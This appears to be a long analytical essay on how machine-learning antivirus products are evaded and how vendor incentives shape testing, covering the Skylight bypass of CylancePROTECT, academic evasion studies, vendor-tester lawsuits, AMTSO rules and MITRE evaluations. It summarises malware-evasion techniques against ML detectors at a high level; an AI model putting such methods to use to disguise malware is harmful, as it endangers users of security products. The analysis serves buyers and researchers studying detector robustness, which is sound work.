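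The last missing measurement is how long an evasion keeps working. In the cost formula, a vendor that responds quickly reduces n, the number of files over which attackers can spread their costs. Windows Defender took 14 minutes to start blocking Bad Rabbit after first letting it through. A seller of packed malware could tolerate a 14-minute delay if each customer's files looked new, but not if the product had learned to recognize the packing service itself. A test on a frozen model can't show which of these would happen.

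## What have outsiders found, and how far can their evidence be trusted?

Outside researchers often explain how they got past a security product, which criminals seldom do, and they can test products whose makers have published no attacks on them. In July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that it could get almost any malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion earlier that year.

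### A week's work

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, and his colleague Shahar Zini reverse-engineered Cylance's antimalware product. They found that its model gave too much weight to some signs that a file was harmless, and that the same simple alteration could exploit this in many files. Both men had long experience of getting past security products, but they wrote that they were "not AI experts". Ashkenazy said the research and write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

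The alteration worked on all ten programs in a list of the top malware for May 2019. Skylight then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts the success rate at over 83%, and Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) at about 84%. A stronger version of the alteration worked on 340 of the files, or 88.54%.

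The altered malware evaded the model by a wide margin. Its average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 (most malicious) to 1 (most harmless). Skylight also ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and the product didn't stop it. Skylight's work is therefore closer to a product test than most of the vendors' published self-tests are.

However, Skylight doesn't say how many of the 384 files it ran, or which of the product's optional protections were on. Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* records that, after the disclosure, Cylance's partners and customers were advised to set two of these protections, memory protection and script control, to block threats. Customers who had already done so may have been safer than Skylight's result suggests, though the advice includes no claim that either setting would have stopped the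 attack.

Skylight told a journalist about the bypass before it told Cylance. Ashkenazy explained that he didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible" and said it had damaged Skylight's credibility. He noted that researchers usually warn the vendor first, partly to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest.

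Skylight at first withheld the details others would have needed to copy the attack. It released them that September while stating that Cylance's home edition was still vulnerable, a decision that is harder to defend. None of this makes the measurements wrong.

### Was the bypass universal?

Cylance confirmed the problem on the day Skylight published. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said the problem could be used to get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", which it didn't specify, but was "not a universal bypass".

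The dispute is partly about the word "universal", by which Skylight meant that the same method could be applied to almost any malicious program. It had reported that some altered files were still detected. But the two companies also found different success rates. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, gave Skylight's rate as approximately 85% and the rate from Cylance's internal testing as 50% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), also known as note VU#489481.

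Sampling error can't explain that gap, because with 384 files it is only about plus or minus four percentage points. The companies probably used different files, settings or definitions of success, but the note gives no details of Cylance's test. Cylance had good reason to prefer a low figure, so its 50% is good evidence that the problem was serious. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort "either way".

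### What the fix could stop

Cylance described a fix in three parts:

- It added controls to the software that extracts a file's features, to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score.
- It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The company sent the patch to customers automatically and told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC, however, judged that the patch should stop Skylight's specific attack and make similar ones harder to find, but that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to add other layers of protection. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, referred users to CERT/CC's note the next day but added no evidence.

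CERT/CC reports no test of the patched product. It based its doubts on successful attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of a program file makes such attacks harder. Still, its prediction is plausible because retraining against one attack often leaves a detector open to others.

Skylight couldn't settle the matter either. In September it said it had been unable to check the business edition, and asked readers who had access to that edition to check it.

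Ashkenazy had warned that Cylance could quickly block the known attack but would find the underlying bias much harder to remove. He believed the bias was there to prevent false alarms and that removing it might bring them back. Cylance's description of the fix suggests that it did more than block one attack. But the description includes neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for the repaired model, so outsiders can't tell how the fix affected detection or false alarms.

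### What Cylance had promised

Before the bypass, Cylance had advertised that its model could recognize malware created after the model was trained. Scheferman (2017) wrote on the company's blog, in *AI's Unique Ability to Stop Tomorrow's Threats, Today*, that AI could "truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years". The company called this lead time its "predictive advantage".

Cylance (2018) told customers that it could protect them from threats "which will not exist for years to come", and it had some evidence for this. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), which Cylance commissioned, tested a May 2015 model offline against major threats that appeared later. Cylance reported an average lead of 25 months, with a range of 11 to 33.

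SE Labs and Skylight could both be right, because they measured different things. SE Labs tested whether an old model would recognize new malware, most of which was probably not designed to beat it. Skylight took malware that the model already recognized, including the WannaCry ransomware from 2017, and made it look harmless to the model. A long predictive advantage does not protect against this kind of disguise, and few buyers could have worked that out from the advertising.

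BlackBerry still used this measure after the bypass, telling customers that a Cylance model had kept protecting them for up to 18 months without an update (BlackBerry, 2023).

### Could Cylance have found the fault itself?

Cylance almost certainly could have found the bias itself, because it already had the features and weights that Skylight had to recover from the product. A white-box test of how far each group of features could move a verdict, like the one Kaspersky ran two years later, would probably have exposed it. Kaspersky's researchers cited Skylight's work as a real example of a white-box attack.

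Cylance may have run such tests. Its chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the company invested "a lot in adverse research", by which he presumably meant attacks on its own models. He also said it was "entirely possible" that the model had given too much weight to signs that a file was good. Perhaps the company's testers never tried this kind of attack, or they found the weakness and the company accepted it in exchange for fewer false alarms. Outsiders can't tell which, because Cylance doesn't appear to have published any attack on its own model. The 50% figure became public only because of Skylight's work.

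### Dozens of engines at once

University researchers have tested many more products than Skylight did, though usually less thoroughly. In *Malware Makeover* (2021), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues altered 95 malicious files until they fooled neural networks built for research, then submitted them to VirusTotal, which ran 68 antivirus engines at the time. The median number of engines that detected a file fell from 55 to between 33 and 36, depending on the version of the attack.

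Unlike many others, the study included a control in which the researchers altered the files at random. This alone reduced the median to 43, so roughly half of the drop required no knowledge of machine learning. Some engines probably relied on signatures that any change would break.

The paper's most striking figure is that one popular antivirus engine, which the researchers don't name, missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack. That is the worst result among 68 engines and several versions of the attack, so it is weak evidence of how a typical engine performs.

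They also report that engines from the 15 vendors that advertised machine learning were "especially susceptible". The medians don't really support this. The median number of detections by those engines fell from 12 of 15 (80%) to between seven and nine (47% to 60%). Across all 68 engines, the median fell from 81% to between 49% and 53%, a similar drop.

In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) altered one Petya ransomware file to fool a publicly available model, then uploaded it to VirusTotal. The number of engines that detected it fell from 59 to 40. The researchers conclude that they had evaded 19 commercial products, but VirusTotal's engines aren't full products. They also didn't test a randomly altered copy for comparison, and in the study by Lucas and colleagues, random changes alone reduced a typical file's detections by 12. Demetrio and colleagues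 call the file "just one paradigmatic case" and cite a larger study as evidence that the attack works on many files.

### When the researchers' own models won

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) reached a conclusion favorable to vendors of machine learning. They compared four commercial antivirus products with two machine-learning models of their own, one based on short byte patterns and the other a neural network, MalConv. They made up to ten small changes to each of 1,000 malicious files and counted the files that each detector caught before the changes but missed afterward. They measured error rates before alteration on a larger set of about 80,000 files.

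| Detector | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed before alteration | Altered files that got through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 783 |
| Product 2 | 0.6% | 35.1% | Between 215 and 783 |
| Product 3 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 130 |
| Product 4 | About 6% | 8.1% | 215 |
| Byte-pattern model | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3 |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 2.8% | 20 |

The two models look far stronger, but they also raised the most false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced those alarms and probably let more altered files through. Product 3 looks better than it should, because files it missed before they were altered don't count as evasions. If it missed a fifth of these 1,000 files before alteration, as it did in the larger set, it would have missed about a third in all.

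To keep their files private, the researchers also switched off any cloud features that could have uploaded them. But in the Bad Rabbit case, Microsoft's product blocked the file only because of its cloud service. The researchers deliberately left out products advertised as mainly based on machine learning, so the study doesn't show how a product like Cylance's would have done.

Product 4 did best instead when the researchers used a different attack, which turned 13,560 harmless programs into malicious ones. It flagged 22 percentage points more of them than before, while the two models' detection rates changed by only about one point.

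The result for MalConv didn't hold up against stronger attacks either. Lucas and colleagues trained their own version of it and, with full knowledge of the model, got each of 100 malicious files past it at least once. When they could see only its scores, they still succeeded with 95%. Raff had helped to design MalConv, so the 2018 study was itself a kind of self-test, and it used attacks that the model happened to withstand.

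### Installed products in 2026

Yang and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their 2026 study. They tested 11 antivirus products directly instead of through VirusTotal, and they named them, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. Their strongest attack succeeded 84% of the time on average and got at least 75% of files past each product. They also made nine of the products raise false alarms about harmless programs. When they rechecked their altered files after seven months of updates, the average evasion rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points.

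This is the best recent evidence that static scanning in commercial products is still easy to evade, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning. The researchers found that most detections depended on a small part of each file, as signatures usually do. Their method was designed for such cases, which they acknowledge may have biased the study toward simpler kinds of detection.

The 84% may also include files that no longer worked. The researchers tested a separate set of 48 altered programs, and about 92% still ran. If the same share of the evasive files worked, the rate of useful evasions would be about 77%. The products' other layers might still catch some of those files.

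### Results that shrink

Yang and colleagues also tested the attack that Demetrio and colleagues had used on Petya. It had removed 19 of 59 detections (32%) on that one file, but against the 11 installed products it succeeded only 9% of the time on average, ranging from about 2% to 36%. The conditions differed, and researchers presenting a new attack have some incentive to show that older ones do badly. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to generalize from one well-chosen file.

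Suciu (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, similarly found with research models that, on a dataset as large as those companies use, some published attacks worked less well than their inventors had reported.

Selective publication would produce this pattern. A new attack that beats many products makes a better paper than one that fails, and vendors have a similar incentive to advertise high detection rates. Researchers who try several versions of an attack also tend to put the most successful one in the summary, as Lucas and colleagues did with their 85%. The median result and the result of random changes are better guides to how products usually perform.

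### Outsiders with something to sell

Many outside researchers also work for companies with an interest in the results. Two of the five researchers behind *Malware Makeover* worked at VMware and NortonLifeLock, which sold security products. All three researchers who altered the Petya file had ties to Pluribus One, which two of them co-founded. Skylight gained much publicity from a report with a provocative title.

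The clearest case is a 2015 talk, *Defeating Machine Learning: What Your Security Vendor is Not Telling You*. The speakers, Klein and Peters, were data scientists at BluVector, a company that sold its own machine-learning detector. Despite the subtitle, they attacked a free antivirus program and a model they had trained themselves on 40,000 files, not a commercial vendor's model. They argued that a persistent attacker could beat both, because every customer had the same copy and the attacker could practice on it in private.

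Their remedy was to give each customer a slightly different model, retrained partly on the customer's own files, and they urged the audience to ask vendors about it. The argument is sensible, and criminals' use of private testing services supports its first half. The evidence for the remedy is thinner. The retrained models shared about 46% of the original's mistakes on ordinary files, but the slides don't give the rate at which deliberate attacks on one model also worked on another.

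Readers should separate what a company with a commercial interest demonstrates from what it recommends. Its results can still be true, and a rival may look harder for faults than anyone else would. Skylight showed that one product had a serious bias. It also predicted that the same process would work on other products that relied mainly on AI, but it hadn't tested those products.

### Products that nobody tests

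Outsiders can test only the products they can obtain. Ashkenazy said he chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and that he had tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder. If a product has no published bypass, that may be only because researchers couldn't obtain it.

Cylance had earlier been less accessible to outsiders. Two test laboratories, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas (2016), found it "nearly impossible" to buy a license and eventually got access through a third party. The same year, according to Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016), Cylance threatened a reseller with "retribution" over a video in which Sophos compared the two companies' products, and Sophos took the video down. Sophos was a competitor giving its own account, but it had little to gain by falsely saying that it had removed its video.

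License terms can have a similar effect without any threat. Fleshman and colleagues couldn't name the four products they tested because the licenses prohibited naming them in published comparisons, even though the vendors had neither paid for the study nor directed it. A customer who owned Product 1, which missed 78% of the altered files, had no way to find out that it was theirs.

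## How do commercial incentives shape what is tested and published?

License terms can keep buyers from seeing a bad result, but more often the vendor hasn't published one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that buyers should treat such silence as bad news, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

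### How a bad result can stay hidden

Suppose detector quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each vendor knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay for the quality they expect. If every vendor stays silent, buyers expect the average of 50, so vendors with scores above 50 gain by publishing. The vendors still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every vendor scoring above 0 has published, and buyers can then assume that any product without a published score would score 0.

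Security vendors clearly don't behave like this. One reason is that buyers can rarely check a vendor's figures for its own product, so a good self-test result is weaker evidence than the argument requires. Another is that buyers often don't know whether the vendor has a result. Ronald Dye examined this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some vendors have never run the test and can't prove that they haven't, a vendor with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

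In the same example, let p be the share of vendors that buyers believe have run the test, and assume that untested products are as good as tested ones on average. Vendors that have run the test will publish scores above a cutoff of 100 × √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)) and hide the rest. The cutoff equals the average quality of all products without a published score, whether untested or hidden, and buyers will pay for that average quality when they see no score.

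If buyers believe that half of vendors have run the test, the cutoff is about 41, so a vendor that scored 10 can keep its score secret and sell its product as if it had scored 41. If buyers believe that 90% have run it, the cutoff falls to 24. If they know that every vendor has, it falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Buyers would therefore benefit from knowing which tests took place, even if vendors kept the scores secret.

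### One pass from five tests

A vendor with several results can also choose which one to publish. Suppose a robust detector passes a test 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, and a buyer initially considers a detector equally likely to be either. If the vendor announces a single test in advance and the detector passes, the probability that it is robust rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

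Suppose the vendor runs five tests in private and publishes one pass. A robust detector will almost certainly pass at least one of the five, but a weak detector that passes each test half the time will also do so about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). A buyer who knows how the vendor chose the result should raise the probability that the detector is robust only from 50% to about 51%, even though the pass is genuine.

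| What the buyer sees | Probability that the detector is robust |
|---|---|
| One test announced in advance: passed | 64% |
| One pass chosen from five private tests | 51% |
| All five results: five passes | 95% |
| All five results: four passes | 68% |
| All five results: three passes | 19% |
| All five results: one pass | 0.3% |

A vendor that publishes four passes and a failure gives buyers more reason for confidence than one that publishes a single pass from an announced test. But a marketing department may prefer the single pass, because many buyers will assume there were no other tests.

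These figures assume that the results are independent, which is more realistic when the tests use different malware and methods. If all five tests always gave the same result, the figure for one published pass would again be 64%.

Hidden tests also hurt honest vendors. Suppose a buyer thinks a vendor is equally likely to have run one test or five, whatever the quality of its detector. A published pass then raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the detector is robust to only 56%, even if the vendor ran just one test. That vendor would have done better to announce the test in advance. Readers of the vendors' studies of their own detectors face the same uncertainty, because they can't tell how many other experiments each company ran.

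### When silence protects customers

A vendor can have a good reason to withhold test results, because a detailed account of a successful evasion may help criminals repeat it before customers have a fix, as critics feared when Skylight disclosed the Cylance bypass. A failure rate alone is less useful to attackers, but it could still help them choose which product to try first.

The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to delay publishing an evasion method, and perhaps a failure rate, until the vendor has repaired the product. It is a weaker reason to hide that a test took place, when it took place or how many attempts it involved, because a vendor could disclose these without explaining how to evade anything. If a vendor publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting its customers or its sales.

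### Sophos and Cylance

The vendor's choice of settings can also decide a comparison. In 2016 Cylance toured with a live demonstration called "Unbelievable", in which its product easily beat its rivals' products. According to Sophos, one of its customers attended a presentation in Las Vegas, asked to see how Cylance had configured the Sophos product, and saw that key protections were off, though Sophos turns them on by default. The customer insisted on the default settings, and Sophos says its product then won.

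Sophos says other vendors reported similar treatment. It also says that in some demonstrations Cylance had left a rival's product with only a check against a list of known files. A product set up this way would miss almost any new malware, however good its other layers were.

Sophos then ran its own comparison, using default and recommended settings, and posted a video, which it later withdrew. Cylance had raised concerns about license compliance with the reseller that supplied Cylance's product. Sophos complained that Cylance had violated rivals' licenses by using their products in public demonstrations, and that Cylance had just renewed its licenses for Sophos products.

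Sophos also published figures from outside tests. In a December 2015 test by AV-TEST, Cylance scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection but raised 26 false alarms, while the group average was three and Sophos raised one. In June 2016, MRG Effitas ran a comparison at Sophos's request, and Sophos blocked 97% of very new malware to Cylance's 91%. Sophos would have had little reason to mention the MRG Effitas test if it had lost. The AV-TEST figures are better evidence because Sophos did not commission them, although it did choose to quote them.

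This account of Cylance comes from Sophos, a competitor. Cylance accused its critics of "smoke and mirrors", and some commenters on Sophos's article took Cylance's side. Sophos offered to rerun its test if Cylance thought the settings were wrong. The simplest way to settle the dispute would have been for both companies to enter the same public tests, but Sophos pointed out that Cylance was absent from nearly all of them.

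### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

CrowdStrike went further than Cylance and asked a court to stop a comparison. In 2016 it had hired the testing company NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately, but it objected to the methods and ended the arrangement. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports one of its complaints, that the testing had identified legitimate applications such as Skype as malicious.

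CrowdStrike then refused to join NSS's public test and prohibited the laboratory from using its software, but NSS obtained Falcon through a reseller. When CrowdStrike discovered the account, it cut off access, and on February 10, 2017, it sued. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) reports CrowdStrike's claims that the reseller deal was a "sham transaction", that NSS had broken its contract and the software's license agreement, and that it had misused the company's intellectual property. Three days after CrowdStrike sued, a judge refused to block publication, and NSS released its results the next day.

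Falcon scored 74.17%, while Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea all scored above 99%. NSS acknowledged that Falcon had not completed the test and that its final rating might have been different if it had. NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told SecurityWeek that the lawsuit, intentionally or not, had kept NSS from debating the facts in public.

CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS retracted the Falcon results and apologized. It said its testing had been incomplete and that the product "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*.

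The fault NSS admitted is specific and serious, and it supports CrowdStrike's complaint that NSS ran the test improperly. The 74.17% result therefore doesn't show how well Falcon worked. But NSS admitted the fault in a settlement that ended lawsuits between the companies, so outsiders can't tell how freely it did so. CrowdStrike had also cut off access during the test, which may partly explain why the test was incomplete. The retraction leaves buyers with no result for Falcon and isn't evidence that the product worked well.

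CrowdStrike's refusal to enter the public test is equally hard to interpret. The company had seen NSS's work in private and said it refused because of the methods. That may be the whole explanation, and NSS's later admission makes it more believable. But a vendor that disliked its private score could say the same, and buyers couldn't see the private result to check.

### The boycott claim

In September 2018, NSS brought its own suit, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, which sets rules for antivirus tests, of conspiring to keep it from testing the vendors' products. According to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS alleged that the vendors' licenses prevented it from legally buying products for public tests. It also objected to AMTSO's draft standard, which required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would run a test.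 NSS compared this to handing out the answers.

The vendors and AMTSO rejected the accusations. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization that obtains products through fraudulent means", as Dark Reading reports. Symantec also criticized NSS's methods, its lack of transparency and its "pay to play" model, according to the National Law Review.

AMTSO had argued that a law protecting standards organizations shielded it from the strictest kind of antitrust claim, in which the plaintiff need not prove harm to the market. That protection depends partly on a balance of interests within the organization. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice noted that AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department urged the court not to assume that the protection applied, but took no position on whether there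 had been a boycott.

Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, a law firm's summary of the case, points out that vendors also outnumber testers in the market. An organization open to both would probably have a vendor majority even if nobody planned it. But as NSS argued, those vendors could still outvote the testers on rules for testing their own products.

In August 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS's claims but allowed NSS to amend them (*Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*). SearchSecurity reports that NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, or that ESET and AMTSO took part in it. Symantec hadn't contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, NSS filed an amended complaint in October and the defendants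 again asked the court to dismiss it.

NSS dropped the case on December 3, before the court ruled on the new complaint, and no court ever decided whether the vendors had boycotted NSS. NSS Labs (2019) stressed that it dropped the case "without prejudice", meaning that it could sue again. NSS said that AMTSO had become fairer and that vendors were working better with testers. AMTSO board member Ian McShane called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

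### A laboratory that hid low scorers

The clearest documented case of selective publication in this record is NSS's 2019 test of the same type of product, in which NSS removed the names of vendors that received low scores and "caution" ratings. SearchSecurity reports that NSS's new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, described the policy as "promote, not demote".

NSS disclosed that some products had done badly, so readers could learn something about the market as a whole, but they couldn't learn which products to avoid. A product missing from the list of good performers might have failed the test or never taken it. In Dye's argument, this uncertainty protects poor performers.

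The policy came two years after CrowdStrike sued NSS over a bad score, but Brvenik said the reason for it was that NSS wanted to focus on vendors that were doing well. A laboratory that also sells services to vendors has an obvious commercial reason for such a policy, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Who pays the laboratories

Vendors pay for some of the best-known independent tests. MITRE (2020) evaluated 21 security products and stated that the vendors had paid for the evaluations. CrowdStrike paid NSS for its private test, and Cylance commissioned SE Labs to measure its "predictive advantage". AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, also receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck, and runs tests for computer magazines and private companies.

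Payment gives a laboratory a reason to keep vendors happy, because a vendor that dislikes its score may not return. This doesn't mean the results are false, and some paying vendors still score badly. Payment may more often affect which results are published. AV-Comparatives includes about 15 to 20 well-known products in its main public series, covers others in single-product tests and tests several more "only internally", according to its FAQ. Internal tests may help vendors fix their products, but buyers can't use them to compare products.

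### What the AMTSO standard requires

AMTSO's standard is meant to control these conflicts mainly through disclosure. Version 1.2, from June 2019, applies to tests whose results the tester or the vendors intend to make public. A tester that wants AMTSO's confirmation must give vendors at least five business days' notice and a plan that explains the test's purpose, methods and scoring. The published report must disclose how the test was funded, any material conflicts of interest, how the tester got the products and what other services the tester could have sold to the vendors.

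A vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge. It must then tell the tester about any feature that interferes with accurate testing and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. The standard uses the term "golden sample" for a product specially prepared to do well in a test. In return for these disclosures, the vendor may check how the tester configured its product and publish a comment on the results. Such a check might have caught the settings problem in NSS's test of Falcon. The standard prohibits all tested vendors from changing a product during a test in order to affect the result.

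The rules on leaving a test are looser. A vendor may ask a tester to leave out its product, but the tester can refuse. If the test plan allows vendors to withdraw, the tester must honor that. The standard encourages but doesn't require testers to explain when they will drop a product and whether they will announce its removal. A plan could therefore let a vendor see its results and withdraw before publication.

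Testers may also reserve early access to results, and the right to dispute them, for vendors that pay for consulting. This could easily distort a comparison, because a paying vendor might persuade the tester to remove some of its failures while other vendors have no chance to dispute theirs. The standard doesn't forbid this, but it requires the report to identify the products affected.

A test can comply with AMTSO's standard and still be poor, since AMTSO states that the standard doesn't assure the accuracy of results. Vendors also had a large part in writing it. Ten of the 15 people listed in the working group for version 1.2 came from security vendors and two from test laboratories. Earlier members included one from NSS Labs and two from Cylance.

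The most important gap is that a test can go unpublished and leave no public record. AMTSO doesn't certify private tests, so the five in the example above could all take place outside the system. Buyers who see advance notice of a public test can ask for the result, but under version 1.2, AMTSO removes the notice and the test plan from its website if the tester never publishes. Buyers then have no public sign that there was a result to ask for. AMTSO could close the gap by keeping every notice online and marking the tests that were never published.

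A test certified under version 1.3 of AMTSO's testing standard, the version now in use, shows how laboratories can limit vendors' control over whether their products are tested. AMTSO's entry for *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products. Only Avast and Avira took participant status, while Microsoft, ESET, Bitdefender, Symantec and two other vendors were "included". Vendors that can't keep their products out of a test can't hide bad results by declining to cooperate. However, the "included" label doesn't show whether these six vendors paid for the test or helped with it in other ways.

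License terms can block this approach by stopping the laboratory from buying the product. The standard prohibits participants from interfering with the purchase or use of legally obtained products. That rule wouldn't have protected NSS, because it doesn't cover vendors that refuse to participate, and CrowdStrike disputed that NSS had obtained Falcon legally.

### Why vendors left MITRE's evaluations

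MITRE, which also runs the ATLAS catalog, lets vendors choose whether to take part in its ATT&CK Evaluations. These tests imitate the methods of real hacking groups and record what each product detects or blocks. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025), 30 vendors took part in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all announced that they would skip the 2025 round, and gave much the same reason:

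- Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote for Microsoft that the decision would let it focus "all our resources" on its internal security program and on new products.
- SentinelOne (2025) wanted to put its engineers to work on projects for customers and speed up its product plans.
- Palo Alto Networks also wanted to speed up product development. It stressed that it still took part in many other outside tests, and quoted its good results from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

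Critics thought the MITRE evaluations had become a publicity exercise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, who called them "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on "PR wins, not real security improvements". Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thought they had become a distraction from building better products. Gofman's criticism is more credible because CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its results.

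Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the evaluations took a lot of staff time and that MITRE had let its annual forum with vendors lapse. He also acknowledged that MITRE tried to make the test harder each year and might have gone too far in 2025. In 2024 MITRE started recording how many alerts each product raised, and in 2025 it added attacks on cloud systems. Both changes made the test more realistic, but they also added results that could make vendors look bad.

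The withdrawals don't show that the three companies expected to fail. Palo Alto Networks said it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. A company can't improve on a perfect score, so another round offered little benefit and some risk, on top of the cost. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the company's conduct as well as its stated reason does. Absence from the test is also weak evidence of a bad product, since vendors with excellent products may have the least to gain.

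### What "100%" meant

MITRE publishes its data but doesn't rank the vendors, so they can each advertise different real figures from the same test. Techzine reports that in 2023 only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score under one reading of the results, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% under a looser reading that counted any detection.

In the 2024 round, MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts about almost everything. Those settings could raise a product's score but would make it unusable in an office. Unlike Cylance, which had allegedly weakened its rivals' settings, these vendors changed their own. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, warned that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only its best results, using unrealistic settings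 or treating the exercise as a competition, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025).

Techzine credits both CrowdStrike and Sophos with 100% detection coverage in MITRE's 2025 evaluations. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike's product raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos's raised hundreds, though users might not have seen all of them. In a separate test of only harmless activity, the products from Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet blocked some of it. Buyers could discover these differences only because MITRE publishes the underlying results, and Forrester says many security staff struggle to interpret them.

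Changes in who takes part also make it hard to tell from the average score whether products have improved. In 2024 about two-thirds of the vendors detected less than half of what they should have, according to Techzine. In 2025 the average was almost 100%. But MITRE's lists of participants show that 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 had left by 2025 and three others had joined. Techzine says the weaker ones left, although Palo Alto Networks' departure shows that some strong ones did too. MITRE also imitated different attackers in 2025, so the two averages aren't comparable even for the eight vendors that stayed.

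MITRE wants to win vendors back. MITRE (2025) promised transparency, rigor and more dialogue with them for the 2026 Enterprise round, and Clancy said it would revive the forum. In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK program. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced it would take part in the 2026 evaluations without adjusting its product for the test. The company didn't take part in the Enterprise rounds in 2024 or 2025, so it may have meant another of MITRE's evaluations.

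More dialogue could bring the large vendors back, but it might also make the test easier for them, and high scores would then be weaker evidence of how good the products are. MITRE can't easily solve this by making the test harder, because the program depends on vendors' consent and more of them may leave.

### The private pilot before the public test

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that several large vendors, including Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, have joined PIVOT, a new program run by SE Labs in London. Its testers imitate known hacking groups through a whole attack and record how far they get. Palo Alto Networks' participation supports its claim that it still values outside testing.

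Participants in MITRE's evaluations know beforehand which threat to prepare for. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* (PIVOT) says that it doesn't name the threat groups until testing is over, which makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test. SE Labs scheduled the testing from July to October 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. Vendors will see their results before the public does so that they can find and fix weaknesses.

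Before its public round, SE Labs ran a private pilot that it called a "resounding success". It listed Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro among the vendors involved. It gave none of their scores in the announcement, but promised to publish the full results from all vendors in the public round.

A pilot is a sensible way to find faults in a new test. It also lets vendors see how they might do before they commit to a public result. Cisco and Trend Micro aren't among the five vendors that SE Labs has named for the public round. The list may be incomplete, and either company could have stayed out because of cost or timing. Buyers could better judge such absences if SE Labs published a full list of entrants before the results and then named any vendor that withdrew.

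## What do AI developers publish about testing their own safeguards, and what do outside tests add?

AI developers also attack their own products, including the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help. Examples of safeguards are training the model to refuse some requests and adding a classifier that screens requests and answers. Developers publish many of the results in their system cards.

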